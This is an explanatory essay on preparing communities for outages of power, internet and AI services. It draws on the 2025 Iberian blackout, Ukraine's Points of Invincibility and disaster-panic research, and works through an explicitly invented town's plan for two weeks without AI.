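Two anonymous people at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the *Washington Post* that they had trouble believing the outages were a coincidence, and one complained, "This is scary, and there is no leadership." *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026) repeats their account. In the article, only one of them withdrew extra cash, although the headline gives the impression that several officials did. The other was fielding questions from former classmates about whether to prepare. Two people's accounts are weak evidence of what FEMA as a whole believed, and neither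 person offered any evidence of an attack.

Vice President JD Vance said on Fox News that friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water. He told them no, because the government saw no crisis coming. That was reasonable advice about bunkers, but it contradicted FEMA's standing advice to keep several days' supply of food and water at all times. People who always keep supplies don't have to predict a crisis, so it would have been better to tell his friends to keep what FEMA already recommends and that there was no need to rush.

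### Was it panic?

Disaster researchers use the word "panic" sparingly. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying disasters around 1950, defined it as flight driven by acute fear, with no thought for other people. He found it was rare, and most later research supports this. John Drury and colleagues studied survivors of the London bombings of July 2005 and found many accounts of strangers helping one another in the dark tunnels and few of people pushing past.

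Buying rice before an outage does not fit this definition. Shelves can empty without individual shoppers losing control. In March 2020, American toilet paper sales on one day were 734% higher than a year earlier. In Britain that month, the market research firm Kantar found that only about 3% of people who bought dried pasta took extraordinary amounts. Most of the extra demand came from ordinary shoppers who added a few items and shopped more often.

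The British advice to store three litres of water a day for three days amounts to nine litres a person, or about 620 million litres for the whole population. That is probably two to four months of the country's normal bottled water sales. If everyone followed the advice in the same week, shops would sell out within days and the news would report panic buying. This is why the *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) tells people to look in their cupboards first and then pick up an extra item or two on regular trips.

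Some of the buying in November may still have been unwise. Michael Mills, who studies doomsday preparation at the University of Greenwich, says people are adopting "lightweight versions" of it. A case of water or a radio is cheap and remains useful, but a $7,000 generator is a large expense for a household that may never need it, and it is dangerous if run indoors. Carbon monoxide from portable generators already kills dozens of Americans a year. Calling these purchases panic could also do harm, because officials who expect the public to panic tend to withhold information, and people then look for it elsewhere.

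### A day without power in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33 Spanish time, the electricity failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Power returned in stages, with the Portuguese grid running again shortly after midnight and the Spanish grid at about four in the morning. The Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack. That inquiry and the investigation by Europe's grid operators both traced the blackout to voltage that rose too high and set off a cascade of disconnections.

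Internet access failed more gradually than the electricity supply. The network company Cloudflare saw Spanish traffic fall by about 60% immediately and by 80% within five hours. In Portugal the drop grew from about 50% to 90%. Mobile masts were running out of battery power, and homes had no power for their routers. For most of the afternoon, few people in Lisbon could reach AI services abroad, even though those services were working normally.

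Rescuers helped some 35,000 passengers out of stranded trains. Drivers crossed junctions without traffic lights, hospitals switched to generators and postponed routine work, and people gathered around car radios and battery-powered radios. Shops that could still open often took only cash, and they sold out of torches and radios. According to European Central Bank economists Francesca Faella and Alejandro Zamora-Pérez, card payments in shops fell by roughly 40% and online purchases by more than half. They also report that authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping €70 to €100 in cash per person, enough for about three days of essentials.

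Rumours spread here too. In a fabricated news report, the president of the European Commission blamed a Russian cyberattack, and many people shared a false explanation involving strange atmospheric vibrations. Spain's prime minister first addressed the country at about six in the evening, more than five hours after the failure, by which time many phones could no longer receive the broadcast.

The day went well on the whole, with little disorder, but at least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal died in connection with the blackout. Several died from generator fumes, and one died in a fire started by a candle. A short radio warning might have prevented these deaths. An AI assistant that could answer questions such as "can I run this generator in the hallway?" might also have prevented them, if people had thought to ask.

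The blackout is weak evidence about longer outages because it happened on a mild spring day and was over by the next morning. Many people could treat it as an unplanned holiday, and nobody had to work out how to renew a prescription more than a week into an outage.

### Ukraine's points of invincibility

In November 2022, after Russian attacks on the grid, Ukraine's government opened public support points called Points of Invincibility. Anyone could get warm, have a hot drink, charge a phone and use the internet there for free, often over a Starlink satellite terminal. Officials put them in schools, council buildings, tents and railway carriages. The government began with about 4,000 and later counted more than 10,000.

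Some of the points marked on the map did not work. Within days of the launch, President Zelensky publicly criticised Kyiv's city authorities because many of their points were not good enough. Jonathan Shelby, whose framework for financial firms separates real fallbacks from fictional ones, would look for the same failing in a bank. As with a bank, the remedy was to send someone to check.

People needed the points again in January 2026, when a Russian attack left about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total, without heating in severe frost. The government allowed people to visit the points during curfew. But heated tents cannot replace heated homes for weeks, and the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, advised residents who had somewhere warmer to go to leave for a while.

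Ukrainian banks formed a shared network of branches that stay open without mains power, so that customers can still withdraw cash. Families bought power banks and batteries, and many switched to a type of fibre connection that needs no electricity between the exchange and the home. This connection can keep working during a power cut if the router has a small battery.

The points would serve people who had lost an AI assistant well, though no one designed them for that purpose. They provide power, an internet connection and other people in one room. A single satellite terminal there can give a whole neighbourhood access to a chatbot, provided the chatbot still runs. If it doesn't, visitors can only ask the staff and each other, and there is little evidence from Ukraine on how well they answer questions.

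### An illustration: two weeks without AI or most of the internet

This example uses an invented town of 40,000 residents, and all its figures are invented too. A cyberattack disables the regional network, and repairs take two weeks. Electricity and water keep running, and phones can make calls but carry almost no data. The council, the hospital and one supermarket each have a satellite terminal. All outside AI services are down.

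| Period | What comes first | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | Emergency calls, the hospital, water pumping, people on medical equipment at home | Emergency services, utilities |
| Days 1 to 3 | Food, cash, urgent medicines, the first bulletins | Households, shops, pharmacies, council |
| Days 4 to 7 | Repeat prescriptions, interpreters, fuel deliveries, wages | Pharmacies, banks, employers, volunteers |
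| Second week | Benefits, rent, school work, relief for tired staff | Council, banks, schools, neighbouring towns |

If residents each spend €10 a day on food, the town spends €400,000 a day, or €5.6 million over the fortnight. About €800,000 in cash is enough if shops take their earnings to the bank every second day and the bank pays the same notes out again. The satellite links could also carry card payments. Twenty thousand payments of about 5 kilobytes each come to 100 megabytes, which a link of 100 megabits per second can send in eight seconds. Connecting the shops' terminals to the link is harder, so in practice the supermarket takes cards and most other shops don't.

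Suppose a town's 16,000 residents normally ask an AI two questions a day each, or 32,000 in total. Most of these, such as what to cook or how to word a birthday message, can wait. If 5% need an answer the same day, that leaves 1,600. If printed sheets and the radio deal with half of those, people will have to answer the other 800. At six minutes each, that is 80 hours of work, or ten people on eight-hour shifts. If 20% were urgent, the town would need 40 people. Residents who have lost web search will ask questions too, so planning for 40 is safer.

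A town can find forty people to answer questions during an outage more easily than its council can alone. The library serves as the main help desk because it has books and its staff are used to finding answers. Pharmacists and retired nurses take medical questions, with a phone line for anyone who cannot leave home. Council staff help with benefits and forms, and bilingual residents who signed up beforehand interpret at the clinic. A tested offline model on the library's laptop can draft and translate letters, but the librarian takes questions about doses to the pharmacist.

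Sweden has a national number, 113 13, that anyone can call for information about accidents and crises, which keeps some calls off the emergency line. A town that set up a similar line would still need its own staff to answer local questions.

During an outage, local radio broadcasts an official bulletin at 8:00, 13:00 and 18:00. Volunteers pin up the same text at schools, shops, places of worship and bus stops. Every sheet has a number, its time of issue, the time of the next one and a plain statement of what the council doesn't know yet. The presenter reads out the number of the latest sheet so people can recognise an old or forged one. Carers and neighbours take copies to people who are housebound or deaf.

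The desks also improve the bulletins. If 60 people ask on Tuesday whether the water is safe, the answer goes at the top of the next sheet and most of them don't need to come back on Wednesday. A council that waits until it has something certain to announce loses this advantage and leaves people relying on rumours.

The plan is most likely to fail in the second week, when the volunteers are tired, some have gone back to their own jobs, and the questions are harder. People who first asked "where can I get cash?" now say "my landlord says I haven't paid". The town could find some of the weak points by holding a four-hour Saturday exercise in which the library answers visitors' questions with its internet switched off. It would learn how long an answer actually takes, which the whole estimate depends on.

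### Food, water and power come first

An obvious objection is that this gives AI too much attention, since people can live for months without a chatbot but only for days without water. Nothing suggests that anyone in Spain or Portugal died because they lacked an AI assistant, and in Kyiv the danger was cold. A town should make sure its pumping station has a generator before it spends its preparedness budget on replacing AI.

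The objection is right about which needs come first, but it is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, partly because the services overlap. If a supermarket chain uses AI to decide what each shop needs, or a utility uses it to send out repair crews, losing AI can delay food deliveries and power repairs. The firms have to prepare for this because households cannot. People also need information to use their supplies well. For example, a family that runs a generator indoors without knowing about carbon monoxide could be poisoned.

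The two kinds of preparation also do not compete much for money. A printed sheet for each of the town's 17,000 or so households costs perhaps €5,000 at 30 cents a copy, and the radio, the phone list and the information desk are useful in a flood or a power cut even if nobody in town has ever used AI. Staff time is scarcer, so a council with one free evening should test the generator at the pumping station and leave the library exercise for another month.
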